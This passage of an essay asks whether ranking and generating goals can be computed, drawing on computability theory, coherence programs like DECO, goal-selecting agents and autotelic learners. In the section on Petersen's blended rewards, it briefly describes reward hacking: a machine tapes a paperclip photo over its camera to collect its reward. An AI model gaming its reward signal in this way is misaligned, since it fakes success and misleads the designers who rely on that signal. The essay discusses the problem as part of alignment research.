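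The economist G. L. S. Shackle came closer to denying that choice could be mechanical. In *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961) and later books, he argued that people choose among outcomes they imagine, so they have to invent what they choose between. He also held that a genuine decision brings something into history that earlier events did not determine, and that decision would be an illusion if earlier events determined everything.

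Deutsch could accept that choosers invent their options and still deny that this requires a break in the chain of causes. Suppose the student thought of making limbs because she had noticed a neighbour's badly fitting artificial leg in the week that she learned to shape wood. Her idea would still be new, even though it had causes. A lack of causes wouldn't make an idea imaginative either. On the usual account of quantum physics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. We could connect a detector to a computer and use the timing of the decays to choose its next goal. Its choices would then have the freedom from earlier events that Shackle required, but nobody would think it more imaginative than before. Research on how people envision possibilities doesn't assume such a break either. Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or*, describes an emerging decision theory that includes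 this research and draws chiefly on psychology and computational cognitive science.

James Buchanan, another economist, made a related claim about preferences. In *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence* (1982), he denied that people maximise utility functions that exist independently of their choices. An observer can describe their choices afterwards as if they had maximised some function, but the act of choosing created that function. He inferred that even an all-knowing planner could not design in advance the result a market would reach.

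Buchanan's view of preferences is the no-fixed-objective reading, which fits the version of the student who came to care about wooden hulls by building them. To support his conclusion about the planner, he would also have to show either that no rule governs how people's preferences develop as they trade, or that nobody could know enough to apply it. Otherwise, a planner who knew the rule and everyone's circumstances could simulate the trading and see what people would come to want. The second claim is very plausible for real governments, but Buchanan was discussing a planner who knows everything.

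### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that living things can discover and exploit new affordances, and that no algorithm can. An affordance is an opportunity for action that something offers to a particular agent. In *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (2022), Renaudo, Zech and colleagues give the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a mouse can hide behind and an insect can land on.

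Kauffman and Roli's own example, in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, is an engine block. It can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinder bores or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Together with the claim about algorithms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any object has many features, and different combinations of them make different uses possible.
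2. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce a new use from the earlier ones.
3. So nobody can list all the possible uses in advance.
4. A program can deal only with possibilities that its designers defined in advance.
5. So people and other organisms can find uses that no program could find.

The second step is true, but it doesn't rule out a program finding new uses for things. We can't infer that an engine block will crack a coconut from the fact that it makes a good paperweight, but we can infer it from the block's weight, hardness and sharp corner if we also know something about coconuts. A program with a decent simulation of physics could discover this use by trying the block against one object after another. Nobody would have to list the use beforehand, and the program wouldn't have to deduce it from earlier uses.

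The third step depends on what counts as a list. Eight to Late's *Complex decision making as an infinite game* (2020), a post on a management blog, calls a decision "non-computable" when its options are neither clear nor enumerable and its facts are ambiguous. In mathematics the word means that no algorithm exists, which is a much stronger claim. A short program can print every string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest, and its list includes every use that anybody could describe in English, such as "crack coconuts on it". That phrase has 20 characters. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of that length, nearly all of them nonsense, and a computer printing a billion a second would need more than a trillion years to get through them. The hard part is recognising a promising use among all the descriptions, so someone who denies that programs can do this needs an argument about recognition.

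Kauffman could reply that some new uses require new concepts, and that a string of letters means nothing until somebody has the concept it expresses. The fourth step, on which most of the argument depends, addresses this reply. Suppose a robot represents objects only by shape and weight. An engine block stays warm after the engine has run, so a baker could use it to make dough rise, but the robot cannot represent warmth. Now suppose it also records its failed predictions. It detects that ice melts sooner beside some blocks than beside others of the same shape and weight, and it accounts for the difference by adding to its descriptions a property that its designers never listed. It has no word for warmth, but it can now find blocks that will melt ice and test them for other uses that its designers never listed.

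The designers wrote the rule for adding properties, and so settled everything the robot could ever represent, but only in the sense that the alphabet settles which novels people can write. A critic may say that this amounts to listing the properties in advance. But the student's brain is also finite and grows by rules she didn't choose, and we don't conclude that she has no new ideas. No rule will help the robot notice something that makes no difference to its sensors. People have the same limitation, and overcome it by building instruments.

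The imaginary robot doesn't prove that engineers know how to build a good one. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) argues that robots have to learn affordances for themselves, because the same surroundings offer different actions to different bodies, and notes that the methods for learning them overlap with those for learning to predict the world. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a design that would organise itself through experience, and reasons that insights into new uses must be computable from the structure of an agent's memories. Kauffman would reject that premise, so the proposal can't settle the dispute until someone builds the robot and it works. But Kauffman also needs to show that no program can extend its representations far enough, and a proof that nobody can deduce one use of an engine block from another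 doesn't show that.

Finding a new use for an object is also different from adopting a new goal. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block has found a new way to achieve an old goal. A new use may lead to a new goal, as when a man stores two bottles in the block's cylinder bores because he has nowhere else to keep them, and is collecting wine ten years later. We would still have to explain how he came to care about wine, and listing more uses for an engine block doesn't help with that.

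Jaeger gives a different reason in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), which denies that artificial "agents" are or will be proper agents. He argues that living things can set their own goals because they make and maintain themselves, whereas somebody else supplies an algorithm's target. This may well be a real difference in where goals start, since a bacterium that stops repairing itself dies and nothing comparable happens to a chess engine that loses. But the student's wish to make limbs has little to do with keeping herself alive, and evolution gave her the drives she started with. If she could develop that wish from those drives, Jaeger needs to explain why a program couldn't develop a goal just as different from the target its designers gave it.

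### Predicting a program by running it

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch also says that no one can prove from his thinking program's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. This property could easily be mistaken for non-computability.

A program's behaviour can be hard to predict and still be computable. For example, one simple rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. If we keep applying the rule, starting from 26, we reach 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps and goes as high as 9,232. Nobody knows a general short cut for predicting how many steps a number will take, and nobody has proved that every number reaches 1. Yet each step is simple arithmetic. Even when the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it, what it does is computable by definition.

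Running a program may not settle what it will never do. A program that has not come up with boatbuilding after a year might do so the next day, and Turing's result about halting shows that no general method answers all questions of this kind. But a very dull program can be just as hard to predict. For example, a program could try the rule on 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adopt the goal of building boats if it ever finds a sequence that returns to its starting point without passing through 1. At present nobody can prove that this program will never adopt that goal, yet nobody would call it creative. So unpredictability doesn't distinguish the thinkers Deutsch has in mind from programs that merely do arithmetic.

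He may not have intended it to. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, which we don't have. By that standard, his remark about what we cannot prove is a conjecture.

### Can we call it utility maximisation anyway?

Deutsch denies that a fixed objective guides his thinker's search. A defender of decision theory might reply that the thinker, like any deterministic program, maximises some utility function. This is correct, but a function fitted to the thinker's whole history can't guide the search, because it is derived from the very choices it would have to guide. A chess engine, by contrast, can use the goal of checkmate to evaluate a move before making it.

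In the interview with Naval, Deutsch says that if Mozart were alive, his next great work would lie outside anything an AI could synthesise from the existing ones. Suppose we fitted a function to all the music Mozart wrote, so that a piece scored highly if it was good in the ways those pieces are good. The function might give his next work a low score because it was good in a new way. We could still defend the claim that he had been maximising a function all along by fitting another one that included the new work. But we could do this only after he had written it, and we would have to do it again after the next one.

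A better answer is to propose a more general objective that the person had from the beginning. Perhaps the chess player who gives up winning for an interesting game wanted an interesting game all along, and trying to win was usually the most interesting way to play. Unlike the function that fits any history, this claim would be false if she sometimes took a dull win when a more interesting continuation was available.

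Deutsch himself seems to supply such an objective. Kagach quotes his claim that all progress has resulted from a single activity, the quest for good explanations. Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning roughly that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts. A critic could say that a creative thinker therefore has a fixed objective after all, and finds limbs, symphonies and theories of gravity while pursuing it.

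Deutsch can reply that people who make progress don't all aim at explanations. Mozart was trying to write a tune that worked, and his understanding of tunes helped him. Deutsch also follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that there is any criterion of truth, or even of probable truth, so he would not expect anyone to write down a measure of good explanation for a machine to maximise. He adds that a thinker's methods and criteria, as well as its objectives, have to be its own. If so, its idea of a good explanation can change. The critic would need a measure that stays the same through these changes and is definite enough to guide what the thinker tries next.

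## Do theorems about computability show that ranking ends cannot be mechanised?

Deutsch accepts that thinking is computation, and he offers no proof of his claims about creativity. Some economists have applied the mathematical theory of computation to preference and choice, and have proved that no computer can do certain tasks that economists routinely assume rational agents can do. If ranking ends were one of these tasks, the biology student could not leave it to a program.

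### Turing machines and the halting problem

Computability theory starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, depending on the current state and what the head reads. The machine halts when no rule applies. A function is computable if some Turing machine, starting with any input on its tape, eventually halts with the correct output. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following exact instructions.

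Because every table is finite, we can write it as a string of symbols and number all the possible machines 1, 2, 3 and so on. We call a machine's number its index.

Turing's result about halting has a short proof. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and any input, and always output correctly whether that program halts on that input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when it runs on its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops for ever, and if H outputs "no", D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. H is wrong in this case, so no program can always give the correct answer.

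A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single program answers all of them correctly, and undecidable otherwise. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever halts, is undecidable. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but if it never halts, we may wait forever without finding out.

In *A Primer on the Tools and Concepts of Computable Economics* (2004), the economist K. Vela Velupillai explains the same difficulty with equations. Any whole-number solution of one example, 3x⁸ + 7x⁵ − 18x² − 427x + 10 = 0, would have to divide 10, which leaves eight candidates, counting negative ones, and none of them works. Equations with several unknowns may have no such short list of candidates. Trying one combination after another will find a solution if one exists, but won't show that none exists. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that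 would decide whether each equation of this kind has a whole-number solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists.

### Velupillai's two theorems

In *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory*, Velupillai (2009) states two theorems about rational choice. The first is that rational economic agents are "equivalent to suitably indexed Turing Machines", so that for any agent's process of choosing, some machine in a numbered list of Turing machines does the same thing. The second is that "Rational choice, understood as maximizing choice, is undecidable."

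An agent can be a computer and still make choices that are undecidable. The same is true of programs, since no program can answer every question about what programs will do. Together, the two theorems therefore support the no-general-procedure reading. They count against the non-computability reading, because in the first theorem the agent's own process is a computation.

Velupillai proves the first theorem by showing how to build a machine that matches the agent. *Rationality, computability, and complexity (1990)* had already defined choice functions as computable functions, which implies that a Turing machine can represent a rational agent. That definition comes close to assuming the equivalence of agent and machine, and someone who thinks that people choose by uncomputable means would reject it.

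Velupillai also uses a construction to prove the second theorem, which states that preference orderings are undecidable. He leaves the details to his book *Computable Economics* (1999), which replaces standard optimisation problems with questions about what algorithms can decide. One generally proves undecidability by numbering the options so that a program can take them as inputs, matching each instance of a problem known to be undecidable with a comparison between options, and inferring that a method for making all the comparisons would solve the undecidable problem.

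A referee asked Velupillai why rational choice should correspond to all Turing machines, and not only to those that finish within a reasonable time. Velupillai called the point obviously important but did not pursue it in the paper. It matters a good deal for the student, because if her way of choosing always finished within a week, we could find out what she would choose by running the equivalent machine until it stopped.

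Velupillai (2010) makes a stronger claim in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*. He argues that if a system can simulate every Turing machine, nothing it does can be related, in any "useful sense", to the optimising that economists attribute to rational agents. He needs the word "useful" because any deterministic process maximises some function fitted to its history. Even so, the claim is hard to accept as it stands, because an ordinary computer with enough memory can simulate any Turing machine and can also run a chess engine that searches for the move with the highest score.

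### A preference that would solve the halting problem

A simple example shows how a preference can be undecidable. Suppose that someone offers the student a choice of tickets. For each program *n*, ticket A(*n*) pays £1,000 if the program ever halts and nothing if it doesn't. Ticket B pays £1 for certain. She cares only about the amount, and doesn't mind if the money arrives so late that only her descendants can collect it. By her own standard, then, A(*n*) is better than B exactly when program *n* halts. The argument runs:

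1. Suppose that some program M can decide, for every *n*, which of A(*n*) and B is better by her standard.
2. To find out whether program *n* halts, give M a description of A(*n*) and B.
3. If M outputs A(*n*), program *n* halts. If M outputs B, it never halts.
4. M would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so M does not exist.

Her preferences are complete and transitive, and a utility function represents them with values of 1,000, 1 and 0. As with the plans for getting a permanent post, every comparison has a correct answer, but no program can find all the answers.

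She is also no better than a computer at these comparisons. Suppose program *n* is the one that tests the halving-and-tripling rule and halts if it finds an exception. Nobody knows whether it will ever halt, so nobody knows whether its ticket is worth more than B.

The student could still choose a ticket sensibly. If she thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the program halts, its ticket is worth £10 on average, and she should take it. She would sometimes end up with the worse ticket, but so would a program that made the same calculation. Ranking the tickets by what they will actually pay is undecidable, but decision theorists don't require anyone to do that.

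### When are choices and preferences computable?

Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, asks when a machine could make the choices that economists call rational. He describes an agent by a choice function, which takes each menu of options and returns the ones the agent chooses. Following Marcel Richter, he calls the choices rational if a single preference relation explains them all. If the student picks only boatbuilding from a menu of medicine, boatbuilding and limb-making, but only medicine when limb-making is removed, no preference relation explains both choices.

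Lewis begins with a theorem that Kramer published in 1974 about finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. No finite automaton can pick the best option from every finite menu if the agent's ranking has infinitely many levels, where two options share a level only if the agent is indifferent between them. Roughly speaking, the machine would need a different output string for each of infinitely many options, but the strings would all have the same length, and there are only finitely many of those (17,576, for example, for three English letters). It would therefore produce the same output for two different options, even though each is the correct choice when it is the only option on the menu.

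This obstacle comes from limited memory, and a Turing machine can often avoid it. If the options are whole numbers and larger is better, the machine has enough tape to compare numbers of any length. Lewis therefore considers a harder case, in which the options form a continuum, like exact quantities of goods. The machine works with approximations of these options. He proves that rational choice is then "recursively unsolvable", meaning that no Turing machine can carry it out in general. Yet he also proves that if a program can recognise which options are on a particular menu, another can recognise which of them the agent chooses.

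The tickets show how both results can be true. If the menu contains only A(*n*) and B, the student chooses one ticket, and a trivial program can recognise it. But no program can find the right trivial program for every *n*. Lewis concludes that we should distinguish representing rational choice in computable terms from having a machine that carries it out.

Later results were more encouraging. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, restrict agents to computable quantities, numbers such as π that a program can approximate as closely as we like. They call a preference between bundles of goods computable if a program can confirm that one bundle is better than another whenever it is, even if the program may run for ever when it is not. The student's ranking of tickets would fail even this lenient test, because no program can confirm that B is better than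 A(*n*) in every case where it is.

Their first theorem is that a preference is computable exactly when some computable utility function represents it. The theorem doesn't support someone who grants that an agent's preferences are computable but hopes to find something uncomputable in her utilities.

Indifference is harder for a program to establish than preference. Two programs may produce quantities that agree to a million decimal places and differ at the next, so a computer can discover that two quantities differ but can't always establish that they are equal. This affects some natural ways of ranking ends. Suppose the student puts usefulness first and lets handwork count only when two careers are exactly equally useful. If usefulness were a quantity with endless decimal places, no program could apply her rule in every case, because it would have to recognise exact ties. Richter and Wong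 also point out that a computable preference stays the same under any small enough change in the options, and hers would not. But if she scores usefulness out of ten, a few lines of code can apply the rule. This kind of uncomputability comes from the model, since no person judges careers to endless decimal places.

An agent with a computable utility function may still be unable to compute the best option, because some computable functions have no computable maximum within a computable budget. Richter and Wong prove that a consumer can always compute a best affordable bundle if her utility function is quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. If there is always a single best bundle, the same program can compute it from any prices and income.

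Quasiconcavity is a reasonable assumption about preferences for bread and cheese, but less plausible for final ends. The student might be happy as a doctor or as a boatbuilder, but miserable dividing her week between the two. The theorem would then give no guarantee, though she wouldn't need one with so few options.

### Why a short list is different

There are six ways to rank three careers without ties, and for each there is a one-line program that prints it. If the student has such a ranking, one of the six programs prints it. Richter and Wong make a similar point about consumers, that any function assigning computable quantities to a finite list of prices and incomes is computable.

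Velupillai denies that making the goods finite gets rid of uncomputable preferences. The closing pages of his 2009 paper suggest how this could be reconciled with the existence of the six programs. There he quotes the logician Emil Post, who wrote that any finite set of whole numbers is decidable, because we can compare a number with each member in turn. Post added that this means only that a test exists, not that we can discover the members from some definition of the set.

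The tickets A(1) to A(10) can be sorted in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways into those better than B and those worse. We could write a table for each way, and one of the tables would be correct, but no program can produce the correct table for every batch of ten. So a table can hold any finite ranking, but we may not be able to tell which table is correct.

The student's careers are easier to rank because somebody can ask her. If she has settled preferences, three questions are enough to fill in her table. If she doesn't, the questions will fail because she has no ranking, not because her ranking is uncomputable. Someone who thinks that careers are like tickets would need to show that comparing careers involves an undecidable problem. It isn't enough that the comparison is difficult or that she doesn't know how she makes it.

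The theorems don't support the belief that the student arrives at her ranking by uncomputable means, though someone could still hold it. Velupillai denies that rules of thumb take people beyond the limits of Turing machines, and compares the idea to building a machine that violates the second law of thermodynamics. He also prints a letter from May 2000 in which Herbert Simon told him that Turing computability is "an outer boundary" and that any theory requiring more power is irrelevant to human rationality. Simon distinguished the problems within that boundary that a computer could solve in principle, but not in any reasonable time, from the much smaller range that people can handle exactly. He thought that most of our decisions fall outside that smaller range, so we settle for options that are good enough. If he was right, time and patience will limit the student long before computability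 does.

The best-known attempt to prove that people can do more than machines comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and, later, the physicist Roger Penrose. They rely on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, with rules that a computer could check, leaves some true sentence unproved. They argue that a person can see that this sentence is true, so her mind is not equivalent to the system. The standard reply is that Gödel's argument shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, which the system can normally prove too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person would have to know that the system is consistent. Nobody knows this of any system complicated enough to match a human mind, and people often contradict themselves. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that people have a special ability to recognise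 truths of arithmetic. We would still need a reason to think that choosing a career depends on that ability.

### What no universal method can do

The theorems do rule out some ambitious projects, such as a program that could rank any two plans, however complicated, by any given objective. That program could rank the tickets, which no program can do.

Checking whether an agent's preferences are consistent can be impossible too, even when the agent answers every question promptly. Suppose an agent compares options numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and prefers the higher number except in one case. When it compares option *k* with option *k* + 2, it first runs a fixed program for *k* steps, and if the program halts at exactly step *k*, it prefers option *k*. If the program never halts, the agent's ranking is consistent. If the program halts at step 40, the agent prefers 42 to 41, 41 to 40, and 40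 to 42. A method that could tell, for every agent of this kind, whether its preferences contain a cycle would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Rice's theorem, which appeared in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets* (1953), extends the limit to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No single program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. So no single program can determine from the code, for every agent, whether that agent would ever rank cruelty above kindness.

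These limits apply to methods that must work for every agent, but a designer can choose an agent that is easier to check. If the agent ranks options by a weighted sum with fixed weights, its preferences can't form a cycle, so nobody needs to examine them one by one. If it has only ten options, a computer can quickly compare all 45 pairs and look for cycles.

A related limit applies to observers who have only a record of an agent's choices. Seo and Thorson (2021), in *Computable Approaches to Rational Choice and Decision-Making*, measure the complexity of choices using algorithmic complexity, on which a sequence is random if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. They show that, under very general conditions, theories of rational choice have no effective procedure for identifying sequences of choices as random. Suppose the student changes her goals every few months for the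 rest of her life, and her friends can find no pattern in the changes. A short program could still have produced the whole sequence, so her friends could be wrong to conclude that she follows no rule.

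## Which procedures for ranking and generating goals have been programmed?

No program can rank every pair of plans correctly, but a program may still rank the few goals that a biology student is considering. Since the 1990s, researchers have written programs that rank goals and others that choose which goals to work on next. All of them need a person to supply something beforehand, such as a list of goals, a set of weights or a rule for choosing.

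### Accepting the goals that fit together

The philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram wrote a program called DECO, short for "Deliberative Coherence", which evaluates goals and actions at the same time. In *Inference to the Best Plan* (1995), they complained that decision theory leaves preferences "basic and mysterious", and proposed that people arrive at preferences by looking for the combination of actions and goals that fits together best. Thagard and Verbeurgt stated this idea as an exact problem in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997).

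Each goal or action is a node in a network. A positive link joins two nodes if one helps to achieve the other, and a negative link joins two that are hard to combine. Every link has a weight. The task is to accept some nodes and reject the rest. Accepting both ends of a positive link satisfies it, and so does rejecting both. Accepting one end of a negative link and rejecting the other satisfies that link. The coherence of the result is

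W = the sum of the weights of all the satisfied links

and the best solution is the one with the highest W. Some goals also matter to a person for reasons that have nothing to do with fit, such as a biological need or her upbringing. DECO joins each of these goals to a special node that is always active, and the weight of that link is the goal's priority.

Suppose the student has an offer from a medical school in her mother's town. Besides the special node, her network has four nodes: taking the place, being useful, living near her mother, and working with her hands. We can make up some weights:

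| Link | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of working with her hands | positive | 6 |
| Priority of being useful | positive | 5 |
| Priority of living near her mother | positive | 5 |
| Taking the place and being useful | positive | 4 |
| Taking the place and living near her mother | positive | 4 |
| Taking the place and working with her hands | negative | 8 |

There are 16 ways to accept or reject four nodes. These three have the highest totals:

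| Medical school | Being useful | Near her mother | Handwork | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the place | accept | accept | reject | 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 26 |
| Take the place | accept | accept | accept | 6 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 24 |
| Decline it | accept | accept | accept | 6 + 5 + 5 + 8 = 24 |

The most coherent plan is to take the place at medical school and give up handwork. Handwork started with the highest priority, but the other two goals outweighed it because both support going to medical school.

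A calculation like Howard Raiffa's would instead advise the student to decline the place. It multiplies the importance of each goal by how much the action helps or harms it, so taking the place scores 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 − 6 × 8 = −8. The importance of handwork stays at 6 in this calculation, whereas the coherence method can drop the goal. *How to Make Decisions* (Thagard, 2001) gives a similar example of students planning a weekend, who may begin by wanting above all to have fun, then decide that fun matters less because it conflicts with studying for an exam.

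One worry, though, is that even if we raise the weight of the conflict between medicine and handwork from 8 to 80, the program still recommends medicine, by 98 to 96. Giving up handwork satisfies the negative link just as well as declining the place does, so how badly the two conflict doesn't affect the choice. A friend of the student might call this sour grapes. A defender could answer that if handwork mattered so much to her, its priority should have been higher. With a priority of 9 the program would recommend declining, but the student has to supply that priority herself.

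DECO gives each node a level of activation between −1 and 1 rather than sorting goals into just two groups, so a goal can lose some of its importance without losing all of it. Activation spreads from the special node to the goals with priority and then to everything else until the levels stop changing. Positive links raise a node's activation, and negative links lower it.

Thagard and Millgram tried DECO on Raiffa's choice between Columbia and Harvard. They gave three goals a priority of 1: increasing scientific understanding, keeping his family happy and being happy himself. They added six goals with no priority of their own, including comfort, salary, prestige and excitement. DECO accepted the move to Harvard, and Raiffa's own comfort ended with much less activation than the other goals because it conflicted with excitement. When they gave his comfort and his family's comfort priorities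 of their own, DECO selected Columbia instead.

DECO ranks goals and revises their importance, but a user supplies the goals, links and priorities. Thagard later extended it into a program called HOTCO, which also gives nodes a positive or negative emotional value. For example, the node for "pain" starts with a negative value and passes some of it to the node for "dentist". Thagard knew someone who would toss a coin between two options and learn something about what she wanted from how she felt about the result, but HOTCO would need to have that information already.

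These programs also do not create goals, as Thagard and Millgram acknowledge, but DECO can show why a new goal would be worth adopting. Their example is an academic whose teaching conflicts with her research until she decides to write a book based on a course she teaches. We can do the same for the student by adding a fifth node, becoming a surgeon, with positive links of weight 5 to taking the place and to working with her hands. Accepting all five nodes now gives a total of 34, while the best plan without handwork gives 31. The best plan therefore includes handwork again, but only because a person thought of surgery and entered it into the program.

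The weights do not change while the program runs, so such an agent can give up a goal it valued for its own sake while still maximising a fixed quantity. This is consistent with Petersen's side of the dispute over whether deliberation has an umpire.

### Why the best combination is hard to find

We can check 16 combinations by hand, but each extra node doubles the number. With 100 nodes there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

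Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that no shortcut is likely to work in every case. Their proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. If every link in a coherence problem is negative, the two problems are the same, because a negative link counts only when its ends are in different groups. A fast general method for coherence would therefore also solve MAX CUT, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. This limit is milder than the undecidability of the halting problem, because checking every combination would eventually give the right answer.

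Programs can still search for good combinations. One simple method starts with a random combination and keeps changing whichever single node raises the total most, until no single change helps. Suppose it starts with the student declining the place and keeping all three goals, for a total of 24. Taking the place leaves the total at 24, and giving up any goal lowers it. The program stops there and never finds the combination worth 26, which requires changing two nodes at once.

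A more sophisticated method guarantees, on average, at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible total. But a total of 24 is 92 per cent of a best possible 26, so a solution can meet the guarantee and still advise the student to turn down medical school when the most coherent plan is to go.

In Thagard and Verbeurgt's tests, the neural network and the method with a guarantee gave equivalent answers except for ties, so the difficulty may not matter much in small cases. They also suggest that people may use a cruder method, considering one thing at a time, so that the result depends on the order. Two students with identical networks could then choose different careers, and neither choice would necessarily be the most coherent.

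### Blending simple values into a complex one

Petersen wants to use coherence to give a machine an end that nobody can define precisely, such as human happiness. A machine with a single reward signal can easily get the reward without achieving the end. If we reward it when its camera shows a pile of paperclips, it can tape a photograph of paperclips over the lens. He suggests rewarding it through several channels, such as the sight of paperclips, the feel of wire going in and the tinkling sound as they land. It would then be harder to fake all the signals than to make paperclips.

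He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended" and "end". He thinks evolution did something similar when it got people to reproduce by rewarding them for eating, having sex and caring for their young. To aim a machine at happiness, its designers might reward it for smiles, laughter, contented sighs, people's reports that they are happy, and the absence of coercion. None of these is happiness, but a machine that had to balance them all might work out that one thing lies behind most of them.

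The designers also have to specify how the signals combine. A weighted sum lets the machine make up for any loss of one good with enough of another, and Petersen thinks that if two values are perfectly exchangeable we may as well treat them as one. He would add rules, such as a penalty when a signal stays too low for too long. Adding a penalty, or changing its size, can change which goal wins. Suppose a medical career scores 9 for usefulness and 1 for handwork, and limb-making scores 4 and 5. If we add the scores, medicine wins by 10 to 9. If we subtract two points for every point by which handwork falls below 3, limb-making wins by 9 to 6. If we subtract only a quarter of a point instead, medicine wins by 9.5 to 9.

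Petersen calls this the recipe problem. A cook can adjust a recipe after a bad meal, but Petersen fears that the designers of a vastly intelligent machine would not get a second chance. He had already suggested in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that balancing many rewards is the kind of problem Thagard and Verbeurgt describe, so finding the best balance would be hard even with the right recipe.

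The proposal is an outline, not a working program. If it worked, the machine would make a vague end more definite, while the signals and the recipe stayed fixed. But it is unclear whether the machine would value happiness. A salesman may study what makes his customers happy because happy customers buy more. Similarly, a machine could form an excellent theory of happiness and use it only to predict which actions bring laughter and smiles.

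### Selecting among goals that somebody has written

Many programs have no quantity to maximise. Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that a goal in planning and related branches of AI usually describes a state of the world that the program either achieves or does not. The goal might be to have enough paperclips, for example, rather than as many as possible. Such a program can have several goals that serve no final goal, and researchers have studied how it should choose which to pursue.

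Belief-desire-intention systems, a common design, store beliefs about the world, goals the program could pursue (desires) and goals it has committed to (intentions). The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, finds which goals are now relevant, discards those that conflict with its commitments, and takes a step towards one of the rest. Because it has these commitments, it does not have to reconsider everything at each step.

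Suppose a hospital robot delivering medicine detects water in a corridor. It adopts the goal of warning the cleaners about that corridor and, because its battery is low, decides to recharge after the delivery. A programmer wrote the rules that wet floors call for a warning and that deliveries come before recharging, but no one gave the robot the goal of warning anyone about that particular corridor. The robot can generate new instances of goals its designers thought of, and rank them in ways they specified. It would not adopt the goal of keeping lonely patients company unless a rule covered loneliness. Dennis reports that researchers have no widely agreed mechanism for adding new goals to such a system.

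She also considers a hierarchy of utility functions, in which higher functions adjust or replace the lower ones. A machine might maximise paperclips for as long as that serves humanity, then judge that the world has enough and start maximising something else. Anyone who watched it would see it change its goal for a sensible reason. The function at the top stays fixed, however, and somebody has to write down what serving humanity amounts to. (Dennis uses this case in her reply to Wolfhart Totschnig about whether such an agent is autonomous.)

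Other designers write values as explicit rules. One system that Dennis describes can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of targets if attacking them would break the laws of war, and another can direct a planner to consider more options. She observes that programmers generally use values to restrict how a machine pursues its goals rather than to generate new ones, but she sees no reason in principle why values could not do both.

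### Learners that set their own exercises

Programs that choose their own training goals come closer to generating goals. Researchers call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Much of the work comes from developmental robotics, where Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others have tried to build machines that explore the way children do when they play.

An autotelic learner has three main parts: a way of describing possible goals, a policy that takes a goal and tries to achieve it, and a rule for choosing which goal to practise. A popular rule favours learning progress, which is how fast the learner is improving. Suppose a robot arm is playing with blocks, and its success rates over two weeks are:

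| Goal | First week | Second week | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
| Stack three blocks | 20% | 44% | 24 points |
| Stack ten blocks | 0% | 0% | none |

If the program divides its time in proportion to its progress on each task, it will spend 96 per cent of the next week stacking three blocks. Once it has mastered this, its progress will slow and it will move on to another task, perhaps stacking four. Designers usually make the program try a few goals at random as well, because otherwise it would never discover that a previously impossible task had become possible.

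A simpler rule rewards novelty, but it can keep a learner watching television static, because every frame is new. Rewarding learning progress avoids this problem, because the learner can't get better at predicting static.

How new the goals can be depends on how the learner describes them. If a goal is a set of positions for the blocks, the learner can choose an arrangement nobody has ever made, but it can't decide to paint them. If it describes goals in words, it can recombine phrases it has learned. After learning to lift the red block and paint the blue one, it might try to paint the red one. Some researchers have language models propose goals, which greatly widens the range. The learner still needs a way to tell whether it has achieved a goal, and designers often supply this too.

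Kate, the surgeon in David Schmidtz's example, chose surgery to achieve her maieutic end of settling on a career, but pursued it for another reason. Learning progress plays a similar role for the robot, which chooses to stack three blocks because it is improving at that. While it is stacking, though, its reward depends only on where the blocks are. Unlike Kate, who went on caring about surgery, the robot abandons a goal when it stops improving at it.

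The robot also can't evaluate whether improvement is worth pursuing. If its designers had rewarded novelty instead, it would have chosen other goals and had no basis for judging those goals worse. It generates and ranks goals within the descriptions available to it, but does not revise its rule for selecting them.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

The programmers of DECO and of the robots specified how goals should compete. Nobody did this for large language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous number of examples and are then trained to answer people helpfully. Yet they still produce an answer when asked which of two outcomes they prefer.

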